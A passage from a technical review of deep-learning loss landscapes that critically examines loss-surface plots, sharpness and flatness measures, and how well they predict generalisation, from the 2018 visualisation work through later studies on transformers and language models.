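Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that a random walk plotted on its principal components traces a Lissajous curve, the smooth figure made by combining two cosine waves, so a smooth curve in such a plot doesn't prove that training followed an orderly path. When they compared the theory with a linear model trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, the variances of the components resembled those of a random walk that also drifts steadily in one direction. Training does make progress, but the share of variation captured by two components is weak evidence about the shape of the valley.

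The contours behind a path give the loss at points in the plane, but the real path mostly runs outside it. If the two components hold only 40% of the variation, the network's loss at some point on the path may be very different from the loss the contours show there.

### Level and steep directions in language models

In large language models, the difference between random directions and the worst one is extreme. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) perturbed the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B. They measured scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety instead of the training loss. For what they call the most-case surface, they moved each model's weights along a single unscaled Gaussian direction, after finding that different random directions gave nearly identical curves.

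The scores stayed almost level up to a certain distance and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics score remained at 0.84 and the general-knowledge score at 0.76 until the noise on each weight reached a standard deviation of 0.0015. The coding score began at 0.88 and fell to 0.80 at 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Chen and colleagues describe the scores inside this basin as literally unchanged, which is true of mathematics and general knowledge but only roughly true of coding.

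For the worst-case surface, an optimiser searched for the most damaging direction of the same length. All the scores collapsed at the smallest step in the plot. The search may have missed the very worst direction, but it shows that extremely steep ones exist.

Both results are possible because there are so many weights. Noise of 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights is a step of length 0.003 × √(7 × 10⁹), or about 251, but it typically moves the weights by only 0.003 along any one direction fixed in advance. A worst-case step of the same length goes entirely in the damaging direction, so it moves the weights about 84,000 times as far that way.

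Chen and colleagues also tested statistically whether the phrase "most directions" was justified. They drew 100,000 random samples for Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, a benchmark that checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, and counted how often the score stayed at its best value. They then used the Clopper-Pearson method to calculate a lower limit for the true share of directions where this happens, and found with 99% confidence that it is more than 90%. Reaching that limit requires the score to stay at its best value in about 90,250 of the samples.

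The test covers one model and one benchmark, and the distance is unclear because Chen and colleagues state the 90% result for noise of 0.01 but describe the tested range as 0 to 0.003. At 0.01 the same model's coding score would be zero. A large share of level directions also does not limit how steep the others are, as the worst-case search shows.

The level floor also depends on what the plot measures. When Chen and colleagues plotted likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to given text, the surface for Qwen2.5-7B was smooth, with no steep-edged level floor. A benchmark counts an answer as right or wrong, so a correct answer scores the same whether the model gives it a probability of 90% or 60%. They argue that such thresholds do not fully explain the level floor, because noise often changed the wording of a refusal without turning it into compliance, even when the model always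 chose the most probable next word. This supports their view that the basin contains models that behave alike, but a level score still does not imply a level loss.

In a comparison of six Qwen2.5 models, the basin grew with model size. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had no clear basin, and the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. However, the directions were not scaled to the weights, so differences in weight size between the models could explain part of the trend.

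## What the 2018 plots showed about batch size, depth and skip connections

A random slice can hide saddles and steep directions, but it can still be useful if networks with wider-looking valleys make fewer errors on new data. Li and colleagues looked for this pattern in filter-normalised plots of roughly two dozen networks trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the batch size, depth, skip connections and number of filters, and concluded that sharpness "correlates well with generalization error". By this they mean test error, not the generalisation gap, and their results support the claim much better for test error than for the gap.

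### Small and large batches

The batch-size experiment uses the same four VGG-9 networks as the unscaled line plots, in which weight decay determined whether the small-batch or large-batch network looked sharper. This time Li and colleagues plotted the loss around each network separately, along one filter-normalised direction and then along two. The large-batch network now had the sharper valley both with and without weight decay, and it also had the higher test error, by about four percentage points.

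The large-batch minima were only slightly sharper, however. Li and colleagues call the difference "much more subtle" than in the unscaled plots, so most of the contrast in those plots came from the size of the weights. Two pairs of networks are also very little evidence, since chance alone would put both pairs in the expected order one time in four.

They repeated the experiment on ResNet-56 with batches of 128 and 4096, and used Adam as well as SGD.

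| Optimiser | Weight decay | Test error, batch 128 | Test error, batch 4096 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | None | 8.26% | 13.93% | 5.67 |
| SGD | 0.0005 | 5.89% | 10.59% | 4.70 |
| Adam | None | 9.55% | 14.30% | 4.75 |
| Adam | 0.0005 | 7.67% | 12.36% | 4.69 |

Small batches give a lower error than large ones in every row, and weight decay lowers the error by 1.9 to 3.3 points. The appendix contains filter-normalised plots of all eight networks, but Li and colleagues do not rank them by sharpness. A ranking would have been a much better test than the VGG-9 experiment, because eight networks give 28 pairs to compare.

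The experiment also changes the amount of training along with the batch size. Over 300 epochs, their default, a network gets about 117,000 updates with batches of 128 but about 3,900 with batches of 4096. The large-batch networks may have done worse partly because they had too few updates. Li and colleagues cite specialised training methods that give good results with large batches. They don't list final training errors for the large-batch networks, so we can't tell how much of the extra test error comes from a wider gap between training and test error and how much from a poorer fit to the training data.

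### Depth and skip connections

In the best-known plots, Li and colleagues compared ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers to versions of the same networks without skip connections. They trained the networks using SGD with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. The batch size was 128, the weight decay was 0.0005, and the learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of 10 at epochs 150, 225 and 275. They write that the deeper networks without skip connections needed a lower starting rate of 0.01.

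Without skip connections, the surface changes abruptly as depth increases. The 20-layer network has a large central region with convex contours. At 56 layers the contours become irregular, and over large areas the downhill direction does not point towards the trained network at the centre. The loss becomes extremely large in some directions, and the contours near the centre are stretched, so the loss rises much faster in some directions than in others. At 110 layers the loss rises steeply in every direction in the plot. Li and colleagues describe this as a transition from nearly convex to "chaotic", which refers to the look of the contours, not to chaos in the mathematical sense.

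Networks with skip connections show no such transition. The contour at a loss of 0.1 has almost the same width and shape in the 20-layer and 110-layer networks. Skip connections matter most in deep networks; at 20 layers, the plots look much alike with or without them. DenseNet also has a smooth surface.

A chain of layers with one weight each suggests why depth could have this effect. Without skip connections, N layers with the same weight w turn an input x into wᴺx. If w is 1, raising every weight by 10% multiplies the output by 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 with 20 layers and by 1.1¹¹⁰ ≈ 36,000 with 110. With skip connections, each layer adds its input x to the weighted input vx, and v can be small. If v is 0.01, raising it by 10% in every layer changes the output by about 2% with 20 layers and 12% with 110.

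Real networks amplify a random step far less than this, because the step raises some weights and lowers others. But the example shows that the same proportional step can disrupt a deeper network much more. Filter normalisation allows a fair comparison between certain rescaled copies of one network, but it does not guarantee that a step of 0.1 disturbs a 20-layer network and a 110-layer network equally. Valley widths are therefore harder to compare across depths than between two training runs of the same network.

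### Wider networks

Li and colleagues also varied the number of filters per layer in ResNet-56.

| Filters per layer | Test error with skip connections | Test error without |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.89% | 13.31% |
| 2 times as many | 5.07% | 10.26% |
| 4 times as many | 4.34% | 9.69% |
| 8 times as many | 3.93% | 8.70% |

The wider networks had no noticeable chaotic regions, even without skip connections, and the valleys became flatter as the test error fell. Li and colleagues say that sharpness correlates "extremely well" with test error here, and their conference poster repeats the phrase without restricting it to this experiment.

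A smooth surface is not enough for a low test error, though. The widest network without skip connections has a test error of 8.70%, against 5.89% for the narrowest network with them. This fits the flatness account, since skip connections also made the valleys much wider, but other explanations are possible. A network with eight times as many filters per layer has about 64 times as many weights, because most filters also receive eight times as many channels. The extra capacity could lower the test error and smooth the surface without one causing the other. Skip connections raise the same problem, because they change which functions a network can easily learn as well as the shape of its loss surface.

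### Why the starting point might matter

Every architecture plot shows a region of low loss with convex contours surrounded by a region of high loss with irregular ones. Li and colleagues use this pattern to explain why some networks train easily from random weights and others do not.

With standard initialisation, the loss usually starts below 2.5, close to the ln 10 ≈ 2.3 of a network that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes. In the smooth plots, the convex region extends up to a loss of 4 or more, so a network that starts at 2.5 probably starts inside it and may never meet the irregular region. In the chaotic plots, the convex region ends at a lower loss, so training is likely to start outside it, where the gradients give little useful information. In support, Li and colleagues report that SGD could not train a 156-layer network without skip connections, even at very low learning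 rates.

This account uses the height of the loss to infer where training starts. But each plot shows a plane through the trained network, and the starting point almost certainly lies outside that plane. Two points with a loss of 2.5 can have very different surroundings, so plots centred on the random starting weights would be a more direct test. The failure at 156 layers fits the account, but it would also fit any other explanation of why deep networks without skip connections are hard to train.

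The results for ResNet-56 without skip connections are better evidence that the difficulty lies in training. After training with a starting learning rate of 0.1, the network misclassified 6.49% of the training images, but with a starting rate of 0.01 it misclassified only 0.70%. The network could therefore fit the training data, but training at the higher rate did not find weights that did so.

### Test error and the generalisation gap

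Li and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the loss surface dramatically affects generalisation. Their appendix lists the final training and test errors of seven networks, from which we can calculate the gap between the two errors for each network.

| Network | Starting learning rate | Training error | Test error | Gap in points | Surface in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.1 | 0.04% | 5.79% | 5.7 | Smooth |
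| ResNet-56 | 0.1 | 0.05% | 5.89% | 5.8 | Smooth |
| ResNet-20 | 0.1 | 0.29% | 7.37% | 7.1 | Smooth |
| ResNet-20, no skip connections | 0.1 | 0.56% | 8.18% | 7.6 | Smooth |
| ResNet-56, no skip connections | 0.01 | 0.70% | 10.83% | 10.1 | Not shown |
| ResNet-56, no skip connections | 0.1 | 6.49% | 13.31% | 6.8 | Chaotic |
| ResNet-110, no skip connections | 0.01 | 8.73% | 16.44% | 7.7 | Chaotic |

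ResNet-110 without skip connections has the highest test error, but it also gets 8.73% of its training images wrong. The gap between its test and training error is 7.7 points, almost the same as the 7.6 points for the 20-layer network without skip connections, whose surface looks smooth. ResNet-56 without skip connections, trained at a learning rate of 0.1, has a chaotic surface but a slightly smaller gap than ResNet-20 with skip connections, at 6.8 points against 7.1. A difference that small could be chance, so it isn't evidence that a chaotic surface helps, but the result shows that a network with a very irregular surface can have an ordinary gap.

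The two networks with chaotic surfaces have a mean test error of 14.9%, compared with 6.8% for the four with smooth ones. Of this 8.1-point difference, 7.4 points come from higher training error and only 0.7 from a wider gap between training and test error. Training error alone puts all seven networks in the same order as test error, so it would have been enough, without a plot, to predict which of them would do better on new data.

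The run at a learning rate of 0.01 complicates this, because it fits the training data well but has the widest gap between training and test error, at 10.1 points. The paper's plot of ResNet-56 without skip connections is labelled with the test error of the run at 0.1, but Li and colleagues' poster gives 10.83% and a rate of 0.01 in the same comparison of depths, so the plot may show the run at 0.01. If we count that run as the chaotic one, the mean gap of the chaotic networks rises to 8.9 points, 2.3 more than that of the smooth ones. Even then, about two thirds of the difference in test error would come from training error. The plots therefore track trainability and test error better than the gap, but the table does not rule out some link with the gap.

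The best evidence for such a link comes from the wider networks with skip connections. A gap cannot be larger than the test error, so the network with eight times as many filters has a gap of at most 3.9 points, compared with 5.8 for the standard ResNet-56. Without skip connections, width may have had the opposite effect. The standard network's gap is 6.8 points and the widest network's test error is 8.70%, so the widest network has the larger gap if its training error is below about 1.9%. Li and colleagues do not report that training error, but even their 20-layer network without skip connections had a training error of only 0.56%, so the surface probably became smoother while the gap grew.

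### Few networks, compared by eye

Li and colleagues do not quantify the sharpness of any plot or compute its correlation with test error. They write that flatter-looking minima "consistently correspond to lower test error", but some of their comparisons are less clear. The contours at a loss of 0.1 are almost identical for ResNet-20 and ResNet-110, but the test errors are 7.37% and 5.79%. At 20 layers, removing the skip connections hardly changes the plot but raises the error by 0.8 points. Comparing plots by eye works for the largest contrasts, such as between smooth and chaotic surfaces, but it may miss differences in test error of one or two points, which matter a great deal in practice.

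The NeurIPS reviewers of Li and colleagues' paper raised some of these problems before publication. The reviewer who objected to the analysis by eye suggested measuring sharpness and relating it to the regularisation used in training, or to how sensitive the network is. Another reviewer was more enthusiastic but pointed out that all the experiments used ReLU networks, and that networks with other activation functions do not generally have the same scale invariance. This reviewer wanted the title and text to make the restriction clear; the published text does, but the title still refers to neural nets in general. A third reviewer thought a visualisation technique was not a sufficient contribution, and would have preferred it applied to new architectures or loss functions instead of well-known ones.

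The experiments also cover a single dataset of small images, so the ranking of networks might be different on other data.

### Later plots as illustrations

Researchers still use such plots to argue that a new method makes training easier, often without the filter scaling. In *Text2Weight*, Tian, Lai and colleagues (2025) present a model that generates the weights of small image classifiers from a written description of the task. They trained one classifier from generated weights and one from random weights, and plotted the loss around each. The surface for the generated weights looked like a flat, even basin, while the one for the random weights was irregular. They took this to mean that training from random weights is harder and less stable.

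Tian and colleagues cite the 2018 method but change it considerably. One axis of each plot follows the path from the start of training to its end, so it is specific to that training run, and only the other axis is random. They mention normalising the parameters layer by layer, then give both directions the same overall length, but do not rescale them filter by filter. Differences in the size of the weights may therefore affect how wide the valleys look.

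Their accuracy figures are stronger evidence than the plots. Classifiers that started from generated weights reached an average test accuracy of 83.45% over three datasets, against 78.97% for the best random method. This shows that the generated weights are a better starting point, but not that a flatter basin is the reason. The plots also compare the generated weights with a weaker random method, which reached 57.51% on CIFAR-100, while the best random method reached 67.18% and the generated weights 74.18%.

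*Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* makes a similar argument about models that generate human movements. It compares an earlier single-network model with a new one that splits the task between two networks, and takes the new model's smoother surface as a sign that it is easier to optimise. This conclusion is closer to what the 2018 experiments support than a claim about generalisation would be. However, the two models have different training objectives as well as different architectures, so their surfaces show different losses.

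*Mind the Gap*, which scales each direction as a whole rather than by filter, reports that adding noise while training logic-gate networks gives a "visually smoother" surface. It also estimates the trace of the Hessian from 200 random vectors, and finds that the trace falls as a temperature setting is lowered. Lowering the temperature strengthens the noise's smoothing effect, and the paper interprets the lower trace as a flatter surface. However, the estimates are negative, so the surface curves downward on average at these points, and a lower trace means that it curves downward more strongly, not that it is flatter.

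## Turning flatness into a number

Two people can look at the same pair of contour plots and disagree about which valley is wider. A numerical measure of flatness avoids that problem, and researchers can compute it for thousands of networks, enough to test whether flatness predicts generalisation. To define a measure, they have to choose which changes to the weights to consider, how large the changes may be, and whether to record the average or the highest loss they produce. They also need a rule for which networks to compare. Each of these choices can change which of two networks counts as flatter.

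### Keskar and colleagues' box

Keskar and colleagues searched a box around the trained weights w in which weight w_i can change by up to ε(|w_i| + 1). They defined sharpness as

100 · (max L(w + δ) − L(w)) / (1 + L(w)),

where the maximum covers every change δ inside the box. With ε = 0.001, their deep CIFAR-10 network scored about 9 after small-batch training and 925 after large-batch training. If the loss starts near zero, a score of 925 means that it rises to about 9 somewhere in the box. The true maximum may be higher still, because they stopped the search after ten iterations to save computation.

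The box is slightly wider for larger weights, but most weights in a network are far smaller than 1, so the added 1 accounts for most of the width. A weight of 0.01 can change by about 10% of its size, and a weight of 1 by only 0.2%. The two-weight model with loss ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)² shows how this affects two settings that compute the same function.

| Largest change to each weight | Highest loss around (1, 1) | Highest loss around (10, 0.1) |
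|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.52 |
| 0.05(\|w\| + 1), as in Keskar and colleagues' box | 0.022 | 0.20 |
| 0.1\|w\| | 0.022 | 0.022 |

Keskar and colleagues' box reduces the distortion from rescaling, but only the fully proportional box removes it.

### Average-case, worst-case and adaptive sharpness

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* gives general definitions that cover most of the measures in use. Let c be a list of positive scales, one for each weight, and let ρ be the radius. Average-case sharpness is

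S_avg = E[L(w + δ)] − L(w),

where each δ_k is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation ρc_k. Worst-case sharpness is

S_max = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ/c‖_p ≤ ρ,

where δ/c divides each entry of δ by its own scale. With p = 2, the norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, and the search region is a sphere if all the scales are equal and an ellipsoid otherwise. With p = ∞, only the largest entry counts, so the region is a box.

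If every c_k is 1, these are the standard, unscaled measures. Setting c_k = |w_k| gives the weight-by-weight version of adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in its worst-case form. Keskar and colleagues' box corresponds to c_k = |w_k| + 1 and p = ∞.

Filter normalisation is another choice of c, in which c_k is the norm of the filter containing weight k, divided by the square root of the number of weights in that filter. A random perturbation of the filter then typically has a norm ρ times the filter's own, as in a filter-normalised plot at distance ρ from the centre. Averaging the rise in loss at that distance over many random directions therefore gives almost exactly the average-case adaptive sharpness. A single plot gives one sample from this average. Kwon and colleagues' filter-wise version leaves out the square root, so the same ρ gives a different step size.

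Researchers often compute these measures on small random subsets of the training data and average the results. This raises the value of worst-case measures, because each subset can have its own worst direction.

### Very small perturbations

When ρ is small, the loss around a minimum is nearly quadratic, and both measures reduce to properties of the Hessian H. If C is the diagonal matrix of the scales c,

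S_avg ≈ ½ρ²·tr(CHC) and S_max ≈ ½ρ²·λ_max(CHC) for p = 2,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. At (1, 1) in the two-weight model, all four entries of H are 1. At (10, 0.1), the diagonal entries are 0.01 and 100, but multiplying by C = diag(10, 0.1) on both sides turns every entry back into 1. The trace and the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian are therefore 2 at both points.

Average-case sharpness can hide a single very steep direction, just as a random slice can, but worst-case sharpness reflects it fully. The radius ρ also means different things in the two measures, because average-case sharpness moves every weight by about ρc_k, while worst-case sharpness with p = 2 limits the whole step to ρ.

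The worst-case formula assumes the gradient is zero. If it isn't, a small enough worst-case step follows the slope, and S_max is about ρ‖C∇L‖, where ∇L is the gradient. The measure then depends on how far training is from convergence as well as on the curvature. The average-case measure avoids this because random steps up and down the slope cancel out.

### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, derived a measure from a theory of when flatness should help. They single out one layer with weight matrix w and treat everything before it as a feature extractor φ, so the network computes g(wφ(x)). For any matrix A,

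w(φ(x) + Aφ(x)) = (w + wA)φ(x).

Changing the features by Aφ(x) therefore has the same effect as changing the weights by wA. The weight change is proportional to the weights, so the scaling follows from the argument and does not need to be added as a correction.

In the notation of Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, relative flatness is

κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩·tr(H_s,s′), summed over all pairs of neurons s and s′ in the layer.

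Here w_s is the vector of incoming weights of neuron s, ⟨·,·⟩ is the dot product, and H_s,s′ is the block of the Hessian that links the two neurons. A low value means a flat solution, despite the name. With one output neuron, κ is ‖w‖²·tr(H). In linear regression with squared error, the Hessian depends only on the data, so κ is a constant times ‖w‖², the penalty in ridge regression.

The theory splits the generalisation gap into two parts. The first is how badly small neighbourhoods around the training examples in feature space represent the true data. The second is how much the loss rises within these neighbourhoods. Relative flatness approximates the second part if the correct label stays the same throughout each neighbourhood, so a flat network can still generalise badly if its training examples are unrepresentative.

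Relative flatness has no radius, covers a single layer, and includes terms that link different neurons. It is also invariant to different changes than adaptive sharpness is. Rotating the features and undoing the rotation in the weights leaves κ unchanged but can change weight-by-weight sharpness. Rescaling one feature and undoing that in its weight can change κ while leaving weight-by-weight sharpness unchanged. Take one output neuron with weights (1, 1), features (1, 1) and a loss whose second derivative with respect to the output is 1, so κ = 2 × 2 = 4. If the first feature grows tenfold and its weight shrinks to 0.1, the function stays the same but κ rises to 1.01 × 101, or about 102. The weight-by-weight sum Σw_k²H_kk is 2 in both cases. Petzka and colleagues describe their measure as invariant to layer-wise and neuron-wise rescaling, but the neuron-wise invariance holds only for neurons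 in the measured layer, not for single neurons that feed into it.

### Kendall's tau

To test a measure, researchers usually check whether it puts networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps. Kendall's tau compares the networks in pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs).

Suppose networks A, B and C have sharpness values of 1, 2 and 3, and gaps of 4, 6 and 5 percentage points. Sharpness orders A correctly relative to both B and C, but orders B and C wrongly, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. Without ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs is (1 + τ)/2, which is two thirds here. Tau depends only on the order of the values, so it works for measures on any scale, but a tiny difference in the gap counts as much as a large one.

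### Forty measures on more than 10,000 networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and computed about 40 measures for each. Their main experiment used 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout (switching off a random share of units at each training step), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They stopped training each network when its loss reached 0.01, because otherwise the training loss alone would have predicted much of the difference between networks. Before measuring, they folded batch normalisation into the preceding convolutions, which removes one way of rescaling the filters.

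They also measured sharpness by searching for the perturbation radius that raises training error to 10%, whereas the usual procedure fixes the radius and measures the loss. A network that reaches 10% at a smaller radius is sharper.

A high τ can be misleading, since a measure might track a single influential setting. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within groups of networks that differ in only one setting. They averaged the results for each setting, then averaged those seven averages to get Ψ. A measure that ranks networks by depth alone, and at random when depths are equal, gets a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

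| Sharpness measure | τ | Ψ | Dropout only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.148 |
| Worst case, unscaled | 0.399 | 0.406 | −0.326 |
| Average case, scaled to each weight | 0.365 | 0.315 | −0.215 |
| Average case, unscaled | 0.303 | 0.346 | −0.033 |

Scaled worst-case sharpness was the best measure on both criteria. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points to the true gaps and ranked the networks by the result. This gave a τ of 0.714 and a Ψ of 0.487. They write that scaled sharpness surpasses this benchmark, which is true for Ψ but not for τ.

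The other sharpness measures stood out less. A measure using only the norms of the layers' weights reached a τ of 0.418 and a Ψ of 0.378, higher than three of the four sharpness measures on τ and two of them on Ψ.

The advantage of the worst case over the average is also uncertain. Bisla and colleagues trained 2,916 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and balanced them before measuring. Their best measure was an average, the mean loss after adding Gaussian noise to the weights. Its overall coefficient was 0.606, compared with 0.383 for Keskar and colleagues' worst-case measure. But among networks that differed only in width, the noise measure's coefficient was −0.762, so it usually ranked them in the wrong order. The trace of the Hessian, which describes the same kind of noise at a very small radius, had a coefficient of 0.158 for width, so the choice of radius alone can reverse a correlation.

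### What adaptive scaling changed

Kwon and colleagues tested whether scaling the perturbation makes worst-case sharpness correlate better with the generalisation gap. They varied batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout, and compared sharpness with and without the scaling.

| | Unscaled, p = 2 | Adaptive, p = 2 | Unscaled, p = ∞ | Adaptive, p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ over all networks | 0.174 | 0.636 | 0.257 | 0.616 |
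| Batch size only | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.777 | 0.817 |
| Learning rate only | 0.563 | 0.577 | 0.797 | 0.806 |
| Weight decay only | −0.297 | 0.534 | −0.469 | 0.656 |
| Dropout only | 0.102 | −0.092 | 0.161 | 0.225 |
| Ψ | 0.259 | 0.429 | 0.316 | 0.626 |

With the Euclidean norm, τ rose from 0.174 to 0.636, so the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from about 59% to 82%. Nearly all the benefit comes from weight decay. When only weight decay differs, unscaled sharpness usually gets the order wrong and adaptive sharpness usually gets it right. For batch size and learning rate, the scaling makes almost no difference. Weight decay directly changes the size of the weights, so a correction for weight size should help most there. Weight decay is also the setting that reversed the unscaled plots of VGG-9.

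For dropout, the Euclidean coefficient fell from 0.102 to −0.092 with adaptive sharpness, which therefore ordered only about 45% of these pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. The coefficient for the box version was still positive, at 0.225, so the failure depends on the shape of the search region. Jiang and colleagues' results for dropout were also weak or negative, which suggests that dropout affects generalisation in a way that sharpness mostly doesn't capture.

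### How an average hides failures

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to averaging correlations at all. A measure that orders every pair of networks correctly in nine experiments and every pair wrongly in a tenth has an average τ of 0.8. This high average hides the failure, and a theory that claims to explain generalisation should also cover the tenth experiment, or at least include a reason why it doesn't apply there.

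Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training set size and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs), ten times each. Every experiment compared two combinations that differed in one setting, such as three blocks of layers against four. Ten runs of each combination give 100 pairs, and the sign-error is the share of pairs that a measure puts in the wrong order, which equals (1 − τ)/2. They gave more weight to pairs with clearer differences in the generalisation gap, and discarded pairs whose difference could be noise from the limited test set. After the discards, only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between widths remained.

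They then looked at each measure's highest sign-error instead of its average. It was 100% for all 24 measures, so each measure got every pair wrong in at least one experiment. An average-case sharpness measure scaled to the weights did well when the number of blocks rose from three to four, but failed completely when the number rose from four to five. Almost all of its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10.

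This is strong evidence that none of the 24 measures is a universal explanation. But judging measures by their highest error is severe, because a measure that fails in one experiment gets the same score as one that fails in half of them. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also report how errors are distributed, and some measures were reliable in a large majority of experiments. All their flatness measures were average-case, so they did not test the scaled worst-case sharpness that performed best in Jiang and colleagues' study. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* cites Dziugaite and colleagues among the evidence that worst-case sharpness correlates better with generalisation than average-case sharpness, but they did not compare the two.

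The failures also matter less if sharpness only has to rank similar networks. *A Modern Look* compares networks only if they have the same architecture and their sharpness is measured on the same training examples, because otherwise they are not points on the same loss surface. This rule excludes comparisons across depth, width and dataset, where many of the failures occurred. It would also exclude the best-known comparison in the 2018 plots, between ResNets with and without skip connections. Supporters of sharpness can avoid much of the criticism by adopting this rule, but they then have to give up the claim that flatness explains why one architecture generalises better than another.

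### Confident networks look flat

Adaptive sharpness still has a defect when the loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Doubling every logit leaves every prediction unchanged but raises the probability of the predicted class. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, scaling up the logits in this way pushes both the loss and the sharpness towards zero.

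For a two-class model with a single weight w and an input of 1, the loss ln(1 + e^(−w)) has curvature q(1 − q), where q is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Adaptive scaling multiplies this curvature by w².

| Weight | Curvature | Curvature × w² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.166 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0045 |

Doubling the weight makes the adaptive value about 37 times smaller, because w² grows only fourfold while the curvature falls exponentially. Adaptive sharpness is invariant only to changes that leave the loss the same, and doubling the weight changes the loss. Stopping all networks at the same training loss, as Jiang and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues did, limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

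Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed dividing the logits for each input by their standard deviation across the K classes:

f̃(x) = f(x) / √((1/K) Σ (f_i(x) − f̄(x))²),

where f̄(x) is the mean logit. Logits of (6, 0, 0) have a standard deviation of about 2.83 and become (2.12, 0, 0). Logits of (12, 0, 0) become exactly the same.

However, this fix measures sharpness on a different loss from the one used in training. With ten classes, the normalised logits can never give the correct class a probability above about 76%, so the normalised loss cannot fall below about 0.28. A minimum of the original loss may not be a minimum of the normalised loss either. If the gradient of the normalised loss isn't zero there, worst-case sharpness at a small radius again measures the slope instead of the curvature.

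### New objections since 2021

By 2021, adaptive worst-case sharpness had the best record, but the evidence came mainly from convolutional networks on small image datasets. Later work has tested this measure on transformers and larger datasets, and has found new problems with how researchers compute and use flatness measures.

Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many measures are fragile, meaning that small changes to training alter them greatly but barely change test error. They prove that two different schedules for the learning rate and weight decay can produce the same function at every step if the network's output does not depend on the scale of its weights. The weights grow much larger under one schedule, so measures that depend on weight size can differ by orders of magnitude. A properly scaled measure avoids this problem.

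They also examined a measure that combines the norm of the weights with how much random noise the network tolerates. It was fairly stable under changes of optimiser, but for a ResNet-50 it gave nearly the same values on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, even though the test errors clearly differed. Stability under small changes is not enough, because a measure can be stable by missing what makes one dataset harder than another.

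Han and colleagues studied relative flatness during grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and starts to generalise only much later. On arithmetic tasks, relative flatness stayed poor during memorisation and improved sharply at about the time generalisation began. To go beyond correlation, they then added a term to the training objective that rewards sharp solutions. This delayed generalisation, including for ResNets on CIFAR-10. They conclude that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation.

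However, they used an upper bound on relative flatness that is easier to compute, and *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that this bound has a scale problem of its own. Adding the same list of numbers to every class's weights in the last layer shifts all the logits for an input equally, which doesn't change the softmax output. Exact relative flatness stays the same too, but the bound includes the squared norm of the weights as a factor. For two classes with one weight each, 1 and −1, the squared norm is 2. Adding 10 to both weights raises it to 202, so the bound becomes 101 times as large. A training term that rewards a high bound can therefore increase it partly through weight changes that don't affect predictions.

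Opazo removes this problem by subtracting the average of the classes' weights before computing the bound. The correction is small in ordinary training. In five ResNets, the original bound was at first only 10% to 12% above the corrected one, and weight decay brought the two closer. The corrected bound is still loose. In networks trained on modular addition, it is more than 100 times the exact value.

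In Opazo's longer CIFAR-10 runs, rewarding a high value of the original bound lowered test accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average, and accuracy recovered after Opazo removed the term and changed the optimiser settings. But three of the five runs memorised the training data without falling ten points behind on test data, and the other two fell that far behind without memorising. None clearly showed the delay after memorisation that defines grokking. Training with the corrected bound and with exact relative flatness also left open whether a network has to be flat in this sense to generalise.

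## Tests on transformers and large datasets

Many networks in use today are transformers, and developers often fine-tune them, or train an existing network further on a new task. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues found that sharpness mostly doesn't predict generalisation for such networks. Two later papers argue that a better measure of sharpness restores the correlation.

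### Two hypotheses

Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish two claims that people often confuse. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness correlates highly with generalisation, which would suggest a possible causal link. The weak hypothesis is that the flattest models generalise well, though some sharp ones may too. A sharp network with low test error is therefore evidence against only the strong hypothesis, while a very flat network with high test error is evidence against both.

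Their main measure is worst-case adaptive sharpness with a box-shaped search region. For most of the image models they used a radius of 0.002, which lets each weight change by at most 0.2% of its size. They split 2,048 training images into eight batches of 256, searched for the most damaging weight change on each batch in 20 steps, and averaged the results. They did this with and without Tsuzuku and colleagues' logit normalisation, which stops confident networks from looking flat.

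They then computed Kendall's tau between sharpness and test error, so a positive value means that flatter models make fewer errors. Using the generalisation gap instead changed the coefficients only slightly. Chance also produces some correlation. If two rankings of n models are unrelated, τ has a standard deviation of

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))),

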